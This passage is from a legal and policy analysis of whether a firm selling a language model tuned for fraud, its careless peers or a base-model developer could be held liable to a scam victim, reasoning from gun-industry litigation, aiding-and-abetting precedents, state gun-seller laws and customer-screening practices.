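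In 2022 the families settled with Remington, the company behind the Bushmaster brand, for $73 million. Remington had declared bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020. The settlement shows how much a claim can be worth once it survives a motion to dismiss, but because the case never reached trial, no jury decided whether the adverts had influenced the killer.

### A "helpful assistant" advert that hides the purpose

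The hypothetical firm hides the purpose of its fraud-tuned model by advertising it as a "helpful assistant for everyone", whereas Bushmaster's adverts allegedly promoted violence openly.

How *Soto* applies to such an advert is open to argument, but the retired person has some advantages over the Sandy Hook families. The PLCAA does not protect the firm, so it does not matter whether a general statute is "applicable" or whether the firm broke it "knowingly". The $80,000 loss is the kind of harm CUTPA describes, whereas the families had to persuade the court that the statute also covered gunshot injuries. Wiggin and Dana predicted that the ruling might greatly expand CUTPA's reach into business conduct that lawyers had not thought it covered.

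The retired person never saw the firm's advert, but that alone does not defeat the claim, because the children at Sandy Hook had not relied on Bushmaster's catalog either. It is harder to say what harm the advert did. A bland advert for a fraud tool is misleading, and Palmer thought that misleading adverts typically hurt the customers who believe them. An honest customer who subscribed expecting an ordinary assistant has lost a subscription fee. The advert deceived neither the fraudster nor the retired person, who was deceived by the fraudster.

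The retired person's best argument is that the advert deceived companies the firm needed to operate. A payment processor or hosting company would probably have refused a customer that openly sold scam software. If the company's records showed that it had approved the firm because of the website, the website's false description would have helped keep the model on sale. A court might call this too indirect, as one did with Bridgeport's costs. However, the retired person's loss is easy to calculate, and the deceived company has no loss of its own to claim, so most of the reasons for rejecting Bridgeport's suit would not apply.

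A private advert would be much better evidence. Suppose the firm also told members of a fraud channel that the model could win a lonely person's trust and then ask for money. That message would promote crime, as the families said Bushmaster's adverts did, and a jury could see this without interpreting a picture of a jungle patrol. The retired person would still have to connect the message to this subscriber. If the subscriber had found the firm through its public page, the private advert would show the firm's intent but would not have caused the loss.

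The retired person might also argue that supplying the model was an unfair practice in itself. *Soto* offers limited help here, because Palmer rejected the idea that merely selling a legal rifle to civilians made a company responsible for later crimes. A model trained on scam scripts has fewer innocent uses than a rifle, so the argument is stronger against the firm than against a rifle seller. The time limit would also be less of an obstacle, because a firm that hosts its model goes on supplying it, whereas the Sandy Hook rifle was last sold more than four years before the suit.

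These arguments fit a knowing seller best. A careless seller may have published only an accurate description of a general product, and the developer of the base model probably never advertised to the fraudster. The victim's state matters too. Kentucky's consumer protection statute, for example, gives a private right to sue to people who bought or leased something, much as Connecticut's did in 1973.

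### The 2026 draft

A 2026 U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act*, or SHOT Act, would undo *Soto* by rewriting the predicate exception. It would limit the exception to knowing violations of four federal statutes on guns and exports, or of equivalent state laws. A state law would count only if it applied exclusively to gun makers and sellers and set "specific and concrete obligations" about how they make, distribute or transfer their products. CUTPA would not qualify because it covers every trade. The draft would also remove the word "marketing" from the exception and exclude claims based on nuisance or negligence.

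The draft would also narrow negligent entrustment to cases where the person who received the gun directly from the seller caused the harm. That would rule out an entrustment claim in cases like Badger Guns, where one man bought the pistol and his underage companion used it. Manufacturers would no longer count as sellers, so nobody could bring an entrustment claim against them under the Act's exception.

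The draft would also require courts to dismiss barred suits already under way. Gun companies could move cases from state to federal court, appeal immediately if a judge refused to dismiss, and recover their legal fees if the immunity applied. Plaintiffs would have to plead detailed facts on causation from the start, and the draft would define proximate cause to require a direct injury from the defendant's conduct. Foreign governments could not sue. The draft would override state laws that make gun companies liable for criminal misuse, including the kind discussed in the next section.

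Senator John Cornyn introduced the bill as S. 4775 on June 11, 2026, with 15 Republican cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. House members introduced a companion bill the same day. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2026) described the bill as a defense against "frivolous lawsuits" by anti-gun groups. NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, complained that 11 states allow suits under vague "reasonable" standards (The Shooting Wire, *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits*, 2026). The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, agreed that the PLCAA needed strengthening but rejected this version (*Sen. Cornyn's SHOT Act Badly Misses the Mark*, 2026).

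The draft would also delete the requirement that a protected manufacturer hold a federal license, and would extend protection to unlicensed sellers of accessories such as magazines and optical sights. Other laws would still require gun makers to be licensed, but a maker without a license would apparently keep its immunity. China North, which remained a defendant in *Ileto* only because it had no license, might have been dismissed from the case under this version.

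## Smith & Wesson v. Mexico: proof that a seller helped criminals

The Sandy Hook families used the predicate exception to sue over adverts. Mexico used the same clause to argue that American gun makers had helped dealers sell guns illegally. In 2021 it sued seven gun makers and one distributor, seeking billions of dollars for the resulting violence. Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year, but an estimated half a million guns enter the country from the United States annually, according to *First Circuit Allows Some of Mexico’s Claims Against Gun Manufacturers*, a Transnational Litigation Blog post whose author had filed a brief supporting Mexico.

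A federal trial judge dismissed the suit under the PLCAA, but the First Circuit revived part of it in 2024. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the appeals court held that Mexico had adequately alleged aiding and abetting and that the companies' conduct was a proximate cause of its losses. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion dealt only with aiding and abetting and left proximate cause undecided.

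Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns to Mexican traffickers and that the makers knew it. Mexico lost because knowing about the sales and continuing to supply the trade did not amount to helping.

### Three limits on liability for helping

Kagan's opinion, much of which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, draws three limits on aiding-and-abetting liability from earlier cases. First, a person usually aids and abets a specific wrongful act. Someone can be liable for helping a whole category of wrongs, but only if the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Second, a failure to act rarely creates liability unless the person had a separate duty to act. Third, a merchant who sells goods on the open market is not liable for every customer's crime, even if he knows some will commit crimes. He becomes liable if he takes further steps to promote the crime and make it his own.

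She illustrated the limits with two precedents, one in which the defendant was held responsible and one in which it was not. In the earlier one, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug wholesaler had supplied morphine to John Tate, a small-town doctor who was selling it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much by weight. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods.

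In August 1936 a federal narcotics agent also visited the company's offices and warned its officers that large quantities of its drugs were reaching the illegal trade. According to the trial court's opinion on vLex, a legal database, the officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers on official order forms and had no way of knowing what happened to the drugs. The justices upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. They held that a jury could infer from such large and frequent sales, over such a long period, that the company intended to cooperate with Tate.

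The Court had to distinguish *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which it had ruled for merchants who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law restricted morphine because of the harm it could do. A morphine seller therefore had more reason to suspect a huge order, and a jury needed less additional evidence to conclude that the seller knew what the order was for.

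### Taamneh: services open to everyone

Kagan's contrasting example was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Early on January 1, 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in an attack for the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal antiterrorism law. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that recommendation algorithms had spread its videos, and that the companies had done too little to remove them.

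Congress had told courts to use *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) to guide such claims. In that case a burglar, Bernard Welch, killed a man during a break-in, and the victim's estate sued Welch's live-in partner, Linda Hamilton. She was not at the burglary and may not have known of the killing, but for years she had kept the accounts and handled the payments for his stolen goods. The appeals court held her liable. It required that the person helped commit a wrongful act, that the helper be generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful, and that the helper knowingly give substantial assistance. It listed six factors for judging whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

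Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court in *Taamneh*, weighed knowledge and assistance on a sliding scale. A court can more easily infer participation from direct and extraordinary help, but needs stronger proof that the defendant meant to take part if the help was slight or remote. The platforms' help was remote. The plaintiffs did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms, or even that the gunman had used them. The algorithms treated ISIS videos like any others. Thomas compared the platforms to cell phones and email, whose providers are not accomplices just because criminals use their services.

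The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS after approving some of its videos. The Court rejected this claim because the plaintiffs had not said how much money or how many accounts were involved, which left open the possibility that Google had approved a single video and paid $50.

Thomas wrote that the outcome might be different if a supplier provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold "such dangerous wares" that supplying a terrorist group would itself be aiding and abetting, citing *Direct Sales*. He also wrote that a helper need not know every detail of the plan. For example, someone who deliberately helps others break into a building at night can be liable for the fire they accidentally start with their torches.

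### Why Mexico's allegations fell short

Mexico's main allegation was that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Kagan doubted that this could be enough even if true, because Mexico itself said the makers sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms. Direct Sales, by contrast, had given Tate special discounts.

She also found the allegation implausible. The makers sold to distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico did not explain why the makers would follow the dealers' conduct. Mexico also did not name the dishonest dealers, and it acknowledged in its complaint that government agencies only sporadically told companies which dealers had sold guns recovered in Mexico.

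Mexico also complained that the makers did not restrict their distributors, for example with conditions that would reduce illegal sales. Kagan accepted that the makers could have done more, but she considered this a failure to stop independent businesses from breaking the law, like the platforms' failure to remove ISIS accounts. She thought such a failure was especially weak evidence of helping criminals in an industry the government already regulated heavily.

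The last group of allegations concerned the guns themselves. The makers sold military-style rifles, and some pistols had Spanish-language names or images from Mexican history. One was Colt's Emiliano Zapata pistol, named after the revolutionary. According to the government, Mexico News Daily reported, a killer used one in the 2017 murder of the journalist Miroslava Breach. Kagan answered that many ordinary Americans buy the same rifles, and that the pistols might appeal to law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. Mexico also objected that the makers had not adopted serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Federal law did not require such numbers, and Kagan did not think their absence showed that the makers had joined in anyone's crime.

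These answers depend on the products having many lawful buyers. Noel Francisco, the gun makers' lawyer, stressed the same point after the ruling in a statement quoted by the ABA Journal, describing a legal product "that millions of Americans buy and use".

Mexico's separate suit against five Arizona gun stores avoids some of these problems because the stores sell to buyers directly, without a distributor in between. Mexico alleges that the stores regularly sold to straw purchasers working for criminal groups. In *Mexico’s Attempt to Co-Opt International Courts for Gun Control Falls Flat*, NSSF, the gun industry's association, described the case as pending and expected the Supreme Court's reasoning to feature in it.

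### What Thomas and Jackson added

Two justices joined the opinion and wrote separately about the PLCAA. Thomas suggested that a plaintiff using the predicate exception may need an earlier court finding that the company broke the law. Otherwise, a gun company might have to defend itself against what is really a criminal accusation without the protections of a criminal trial, perhaps after prosecutors had declined to charge it. That rule would probably have ended *Soto* at the start, because no court had yet found that Bushmaster's adverts broke Connecticut law.

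Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the "core flaw" in Mexico's complaint was its failure to tie its claims to particular violations of law. According to Howe, she also noted that it did not identify the dealers who would have committed them. In her view, Congress passed the PLCAA so that elected lawmakers, not judges, would decide what the gun industry must do. But she limited her reasoning to the predicate exception, saying that the practices Mexico described might or might not amount to aiding and abetting under other statutes or judge-made common law.

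Commentators with different sympathies also read the ruling narrowly. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasized that gun makers can still be sued, while a Federalist Society article argued that the Court had vindicated the PLCAA but left "many doors open".

### Cox and Grokster: evidence of intent

Nine months later the Court decided a similar dispute about internet access. A monitoring company had notified Cox Communications, which has millions of subscribers, of more than 160,000 instances of suspected music piracy linked to their connections, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Stohr, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, reports that in 2019 a Virginia jury found that Cox had willfully enabled the copying of more than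 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026. According to the opinion, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement". Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes a tailored service as one with no real commercial use beyond piracy. Internet access has other uses, and Cox had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings, and suspended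 or closed some accounts.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, disagreed about the rule and would have kept other forms of liability for helping infringers. AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had taken the same position in its brief, according to its *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

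The standard example of inducement is *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which film and music companies sued two firms that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, and the firms did not control what people copied with it. The rule from that case, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, makes a business liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through clear expression or other affirmative steps.

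Justice David Souter's opinion in *Grokster* relied on evidence that both firms had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost a copyright case, and that one had drafted adverts for them. The firms had also answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films. Neither had tried to develop a filter for infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as use grew. Souter said that neither the missing filter nor the business model would have been enough alone, because many honest companies could be described in the same way.

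He also held that it did not matter whether the drafted adverts had ever reached the public, because they were used to prove the firm's purpose from its own words. In *Merrill*, the California case about Navegar's pistol, by contrast, the victims needed evidence that the killer had seen the promotion. If the model seller's liability depends on whether it knowingly helped the fraud, its private messages may be enough to show intent, although the victim must still connect the model to the fraud.

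### Which rules a state court would have to follow

None of these decisions would bind a state judge deciding whether the hypothetical firm aided and abetted the $80,000 fraud, because each applied a federal rule.

| Decision | Law applied | What the defendant supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales* (1943) | Federal criminal conspiracy | Morphine | Conviction upheld |
| *Grokster* (2005) | Judge-made copyright rule | File-sharing software | Suit allowed to continue |
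| *Taamneh* (2023) | Federal antiterrorism statute | Social media platforms | Suit dismissed |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | PLCAA predicate exception | Guns | Suit barred |
| *Cox* (2026) | Judge-made copyright rule | Internet access | Provider not liable |

Some of the rules will carry more weight than others. The *Taamneh* opinion drew heavily on the common law of torts, which state courts also use, and Kagan relied on that opinion in *Smith & Wesson*. But Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* that its common-law propositions "do not necessarily translate to other contexts".

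*Cox* is a weaker analogy. The Copyright Act does not say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so the justices have borrowed from the patent statute, which does. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the *Cox* rule as a continuation of that borrowing. Fraud has its own tort rules, so a state judge does not need to borrow from patent law. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, sees possible implications for generative AI, but it was writing about copyright claims.

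Many state courts instead start from section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a person liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement to someone whose conduct they know is wrongful. The section does not mention an intention to make the wrong succeed. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking transactions could be substantial assistance if the bank actually knew they were helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The claim failed because the complaint did not adequately allege that knowledge. A retired person suing in California might therefore win on less evidence than Mexico needed, if the firm knew of the subscriber's fraud.

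### Is a fraud-tuned model tailored to fraud?

The retired person could meet Kagan's first limit by pointing to one fraud, one subscriber and, if the firm kept logs, one account. Mexico could not point to any such transaction. The firm would not need to know whom the subscriber was targeting, just as the helper at the break-in did not need to know about the torches.

The second limit, on failures to act, also causes less trouble, because the firm itself trained the model to be better at deception. The platforms in *Taamneh*, by contrast, used software that sorted cooking videos and ISIS videos the same way. A plaintiff could test whether the training improved the model's ability to deceive without seeing the firm's files, by buying a subscription and comparing the model's answers with those of the base model.

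Several of the *Halberstam* factors also favor the retired person. If the model wrote the messages that persuaded the victim, the help was large and close to the fraud. Because the firm hosts the model, it supplied that help throughout the conversation, whereas Linda Hamilton dealt with the stolen goods only after the burglaries. The firm would stress the relationship factor, since it may have known the subscriber only as an email address and a payment.

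Tuning a model for fraud looks most like the "tailored" service in *Cox*. But if the test is strict, so that a single substantial lawful use defeats the claim, the firm has a good defense. Companies lawfully pay for simulated phishing to train their employees, and researchers need realistic scam messages to build filters. The firm's model can presumably still write a cover letter or explain a tax form.

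The retired person could reply with a patent case, *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), which concerned disc drives that could carry out a patented method as well as other functions. A federal appeals court reasoned that a company should not escape liability by putting a component useful only for infringement inside a larger product with lawful uses. The same reasoning could apply to scam training added to a general model. The comparison works best if the firm stored its tuning in a separate file, as some methods allow. Otherwise the change is spread through the model's weights, and the firm could deny that any separate component exists.

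As with negligent entrustment, liability may depend heavily on the proportion of honest customers. Kagan's point about equal treatment assumed that most of the makers' customers were honest, so it offers little defense to a firm whose subscribers are nearly all fraudsters. Such a firm starts to resemble Linda Hamilton, who was liable without knowing about each burglary because she helped with all of them. The subscriber list and a sample of conversations would be the best evidence of how many customers were honest.

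### What a general-purpose advert proves

The hypothetical firm advertises its model as a "helpful assistant for everyone", so a plaintiff lacks the simplest proof of intent. Anyone who sold WormGPT under its original forum adverts had invited illegal use, as an inducement claim requires, and had done so in writing. The hypothetical firm made no such invitation in public. Any honest company could run the same advert, so it does little to help a complaint survive a motion to dismiss.

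The advert becomes more useful to the victim once there is evidence of the scam training. If the firm says it trained the model for phishing tests and fraud research, its website should have been aimed at security teams and banks, because a company normally advertises a valuable lawful feature to the customers who would pay for it. If the firm left the feature out of its public description but explained it in a private fraud channel, it undermined that defense, and a jury could reasonably infer that it was hiding the model's purpose.

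The inference is weaker if the firm told nobody. It might have bought mixed training data and never noticed the scam scripts, or described the model broadly because people did use it for everyday tasks. The retired person would then need other evidence, such as invoices, staff messages or instructions to the model.

*Direct Sales* suggests looking at how the firm treated its biggest customers, but sales volume is harder to interpret for a language model than for morphine. Doctors had a known annual need, while a legitimate call center and a scam office might both hold thousands of conversations a day. Special treatment would be stronger evidence, such as a discount for scam offices or an employee helping a customer rewrite a script that victims had stopped believing.

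### Careless sellers and developers

A careless seller would probably defeat an aiding and abetting claim under the Supreme Court's approach. Like the gun makers and the platforms, it knows at most that some of its customers break the law. Complaints might not change the result, since Cox won despite receiving more than 160,000 notices about its subscribers. Those notices concerned a general service, however, while the warning in *Direct Sales* concerned a restricted drug, and the seller there also filled huge orders and gave special discounts. A specific complaint about one subscriber should carry more weight if the firm then gave that subscriber extra help.

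A seller cannot always protect itself by choosing not to find out what its customers are doing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A firm that stopped keeping logs after an employee reported scam conversations might meet this test, but a firm that never kept logs, to save money or protect privacy, probably would not.

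These limits apply to aiding and abetting, so the warned seller may still face the negligence and entrustment claims described earlier. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could not identify a duty to remove customers who used a service for crime. Thomas added that even if there had been one, breaching it would not have turned inaction into knowing help with the attack. A state could therefore hold a seller liable for carelessly keeping a fraudster as a customer without treating the seller as an accomplice.

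The developer of the base model has the strongest defense of the three defendants. The firm stands between the developer and the fraudster, which also helps the developer under *Hamilton*. Even a developer that hosts its model for the firm could argue that it treated the firm like any other customer. That argument would fail if the developer learned what the firm was selling and then offered it a volume discount, assigned engineers to its scam product or switched off a safeguard at its request. Those steps would resemble what Direct Sales did for Tate.

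## New York's gun industry law and the duty to screen buyers

A careless seller accused of knowingly helping a crime usually has a good defense if it never checked who was buying. A legislature can remove that defense by requiring sellers to check. New York did so for the gun trade in July 2021. It was the first state to pass such a law, according to *Gun Industry Immunity in New York*, a guide from the gun-control group Giffords, and California followed in 2022 with its Firearm Industry Responsibility Act. Both statutes require careful distribution, which New York's highest court declined to require in *Hamilton*. Neither applies to language models, but a legislature could adapt their written duties.

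### What the two laws require

New York's law bars gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing, through illegal or unreasonable conduct, to a condition that endangers the public in the state. It also requires every company that sells guns there to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep its products from unlawful sale, possession or use. The wording of this second duty does not require proof that the company knew anything about a particular criminal, so it covers sellers that negligent entrustment would not.

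Under the current definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 898-A* (2026), those controls include screening, security and inventory practices. They must aim to prevent theft and sales to straw purchasers, traffickers, people who may not legally have guns, and people at risk of injuring themselves or others. The list is open-ended, so a company cannot be sure that following every example is enough.

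California's law is more detailed. Under the definition on FindLaw, a company must design, implement and enforce its controls, so a written policy that staff ignore would not satisfy the law. The controls must stop sales to anyone the company has "reasonable cause to believe" is at substantial risk of using the product unlawfully. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.51* also requires a company to take reasonable precautions against supplying any distributor or shop that lacks its own controls, which is close to what the plaintiffs in *Hamilton* wanted from Beretta.

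| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to screen buyers | Yes | Yes |
| Express duty to avoid careless distributors and shops | No | Yes |
| Who may sue | The attorney general, city lawyers and anyone damaged by a violation | The attorney general, city and county lawyers and anyone harmed in California |
| What they may win | Court orders, damages and restitution, plus $5,000 per unlawfully sold product for the state | Court orders, damages and legal fees |
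| Effect of the buyer's crime | Not stated | Does not excuse the seller |

These rules remove several obstacles that defeated earlier plaintiffs. Judge Weinstein dismissed the NAACP's nuisance suit because the organization had not suffered a special kind of harm, but the New York State Senate's *Section 898-E* gives a claim to any person or business that a violation has damaged. California also shifts the burden of proof to the company. Under *Civil Code section 3273.52* (Public.Law), if a company's conduct created a foreseeable risk of the harm and better controls could have prevented or substantially reduced that risk, a court presumes the company lacked reasonable controls unless the company proves otherwise.

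A legislature could give the hypothetical retired person who lost $80,000 the same advantages. A statute that let "anyone damaged" sue the seller of a fraud-tuned model would probably avoid the economic loss rule. A civil penalty for each account would also let a state punish a careless seller without tracing a particular fraud to a particular subscriber.

### Why the New York law survived

NSSF and 14 gun companies sued in December 2021, before the state had enforced the law against any of them. They argued that the PLCAA overrode it, that it interfered with trade between states, and that it was too vague to follow. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). Because the plaintiffs challenged the whole law before it was enforced against them, they had to show that the state could never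 validly apply it to anyone.

The main dispute was whether the law fell within the PLCAA's predicate exception. The Second Circuit decided in 2008 that a statute qualifies if it expressly regulates firearms, as New York's does. The companies argued that the exception's two examples set out specific rules, not a general duty to be reasonable. Judge Eunice Lee answered that Congress introduced the examples with the word "including", which usually signals that a list is incomplete.

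The companies also pointed out that the predicate exception requires a knowing violation that proximately caused the harm, while New York's law covers recklessness as well and does not mention proximate cause. Lee thought this did not invalidate the law, because some cases would satisfy both the law and the exception. Her example was a manufacturer that knowingly fails to run background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to a person who then commits a shooting.

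The companies' other two arguments were weaker. They could not name any local business that the law favored over out-of-state competitors, and both duties concern conditions or sales in New York. Lee answered the vagueness argument by noting that many statutes use a reasonableness standard and that this one gives examples.

Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run PLCAA". He would have limited the exception to laws precise enough for a company to comply with confidence. He also expected trial judges to dismiss any suit that lacked proof of knowledge or proximate cause. If later courts accept his view, a gun seller who was only careless may still escape liability in New York despite the wording of the state's law.

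On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to the docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026). A refusal does not endorse the ruling below, but the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, in *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*, read it as a practical sign that states may pass carefully drafted laws of this kind. The SHOT Act, the 2026 Senate draft described earlier, would override such laws.

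New York has already sued gun distributors under the law. Boies Schiller Flexner describes allegations that they sold tens of thousands of unfinished gun parts, which buyers turned into weapons without serial numbers. One distributor, Indie Guns, allegedly advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE", which is almost as explicit as WormGPT's first advert. NSSF told the Miami Herald that suing gun companies over crime was like holding Anheuser-Busch and Ford responsible for drunk driving. That comparison is fair for a company with sound controls, but it works less well for these distributors.

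A state that wrote a similar law for model sellers would not have to satisfy the PLCAA, so the law could cover ordinary negligence. Lee's reasoning on vagueness and interstate trade would probably help the state. But a model seller might object that the law restricted speech, an argument the gun companies did not make. Congress could also override the law with one of the AI bills discussed below.

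### The checks that gun dealers already make

New York's duty builds on checks that federal law has long required of licensed dealers. According to Everytown Law's *Basics of a Gun Sale*, the customer usually picks a gun and completes Form 4473, the federal record of the sale, and the dealer then requests a background check from the FBI's system, NICS. The dealer may hand over the gun after a "proceed" response. For most buyers, the dealer may also do so after a "delayed" response if no final answer comes within three business days. ATF's *Facilitating Private Sales* applies the same rule to a private seller reclaiming an unsold gun. Dealers also report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, according to ATF's archived *Frequently Asked Questions*.

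The system had run more than 500 million checks by December 2025 and denied more than two million, or about 0.4%, according to NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low* (2025).

A background check compares a person with official records, so it reveals little about what the person plans to do. Traffickers use straw purchasers because they can pass the check. Dealers also learn to watch behavior, since the real customer may be standing beside the buyer, as happened at Badger Guns. An NSSF training presentation warns that every dealer will meet straw purchasers, and that ATF may try to revoke the license of one who "was blind to what was obvious". Other industry training lists clues such as a nervous customer, someone taking instructions by phone, or one person handling the gun while another buys it.

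Gun dealers can check buyers against the FBI's database, but model sellers have no official list of fraudsters to check applicants against. However, a seller that hosts its model can watch a customer for months, while a gun dealer has perhaps half an hour.

### Smith & Wesson's voluntary code

Smith & Wesson agreed to many of these controls in 2000 without a statute requiring them. It was facing more than 30 lawsuits, mostly from cities, and on March 17 it reached an agreement with the federal government and a group of states and local governments, which promised to drop their suits.

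*Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of Housing and Urban Development*, a summary by the federal housing department, lists the terms. The company would sell only through dealers that accepted a code of conduct. Those dealers could not complete a sale until the background check was finished, however long it took. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home but had to wait 14 days for the rest. Staff had to pass an exam that covered straw purchases and signs of trafficking. If police traced a disproportionate number of crime guns to one dealer within three years of sale, Smith & Wesson had to act, possibly by ending supply. A five-member commission could review the company's decisions and order it to stop supplying a dealer.

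The government also offered a commercial reward for adopting the code. HUD (2000) announced that it would direct the country's 3,200 public housing authorities to prefer guns from manufacturers that did.

The National Rifle Association attacked the agreement and encouraged a boycott of Smith & Wesson. Gun owners joined it, and the company's sales fell by nearly 40% within a year, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account critical of the industry. The company's British owner, which had paid more than $100 million for it, sold it for $15 million. No other manufacturer signed the agreement, and nobody ever enforced it.

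Gun-control advocates had already lost faith in the agreement. Smith & Wesson published its own reading of the terms, which the Violence Policy Center criticized point by point in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). The company read most of the rules as covering only its own products, so a dealer could sell other brands as before. It also thought a shop could satisfy the rule that children be accompanied by putting up a sign.

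The episode shows how a voluntary code can fail. The company that signs loses business to competitors that don't, and it still has a strong incentive to interpret its promises narrowly. A model seller that checks its customers could likewise lose business to one that asks only for payment in cryptocurrency. A statute that binds every seller reduces that disadvantage, although it does little about sellers who hide abroad.

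### What exists for AI in 2026

Banks must identify their customers, look for warning signs, and refuse or report some customers. This is called a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. No American law appears to impose such a duty on sellers of access to language models, fine-tuned or not. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 on the largest AI developers, but those laws cover safety plans and incident reports, not customer checks.

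The closest federal attempt was a rule that the U.S. Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. It would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

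Even if the rule had become final, it would have done little to protect the retired person. If the hypothetical firm were foreign and rented American servers, the cloud company would have learned the firm's name but would not have had to screen the firm's subscribers. The rule would not have covered an American firm with American customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced their own checks on who can use some of their models. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organizations to verify themselves with a person's government-issued ID before they can use certain advanced models through its programming interface. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder to open many accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals access to capabilities it restricts for other users. Anthropic was stricter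 with Claude Mythos Preview, offering it in April 2026 only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Like a gun license, these programs require customers to qualify before they get the dangerous product. But the companies designed them mainly around cyberattacks and similar technical dangers. Deceiving a lonely person doesn't require the restricted capabilities, because a model available through an ordinary subscription can write friendly messages. The checks are also voluntary, so they don't stop a seller that wants criminal customers. They could still help a victim in court as evidence that a reasonable company can afford to check its customers. A careless seller would reply that precautions for the world's most capable models are weak evidence of what a small business should do.

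### How much a warning flag tells the seller

Suppose 100,000 people buy access to a general assistant and 500 of them, or 0.5%, are criminals. The seller's check catches 80% of criminals and wrongly flags 2% of honest buyers. These figures are invented, though the share of criminals is close to the share of gun background checks that end in denial.

The check flags 400 of the 500 criminals and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 99,500 honest buyers, which is 1,990 people. Of the 2,390 flagged buyers, only 400 are criminals:

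400 ÷ (400 + 1,990) ≈ 16.7%

So about one flag in six is right, although the check sounds accurate. Honest buyers outnumber criminals by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the criminals.

The same check gives a very different result when the mix of buyers changes. Suppose the firm that trained its model on scam scripts has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 600 are fraudsters.

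| | General assistant | Fraud-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Criminals | 500 | 600 |
| Criminals flagged | 400 | 480 |
| Honest buyers flagged | 1,990 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16.7% | 98.4% |
| Criminals missed | 100 | 120 |

For this firm, a flag is close to proof that a subscriber is a criminal. Even among the 512 subscribers it did not flag, 120, or nearly a quarter, are criminals. The firm therefore could not reasonably rely on the absence of a flag, and its main problem is the product and the people it attracts. The seller of the general assistant, by contrast, can fairly say that a flag alone gave it no reason to think a given customer was a fraudster.

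### What a reasonable seller does with the flags

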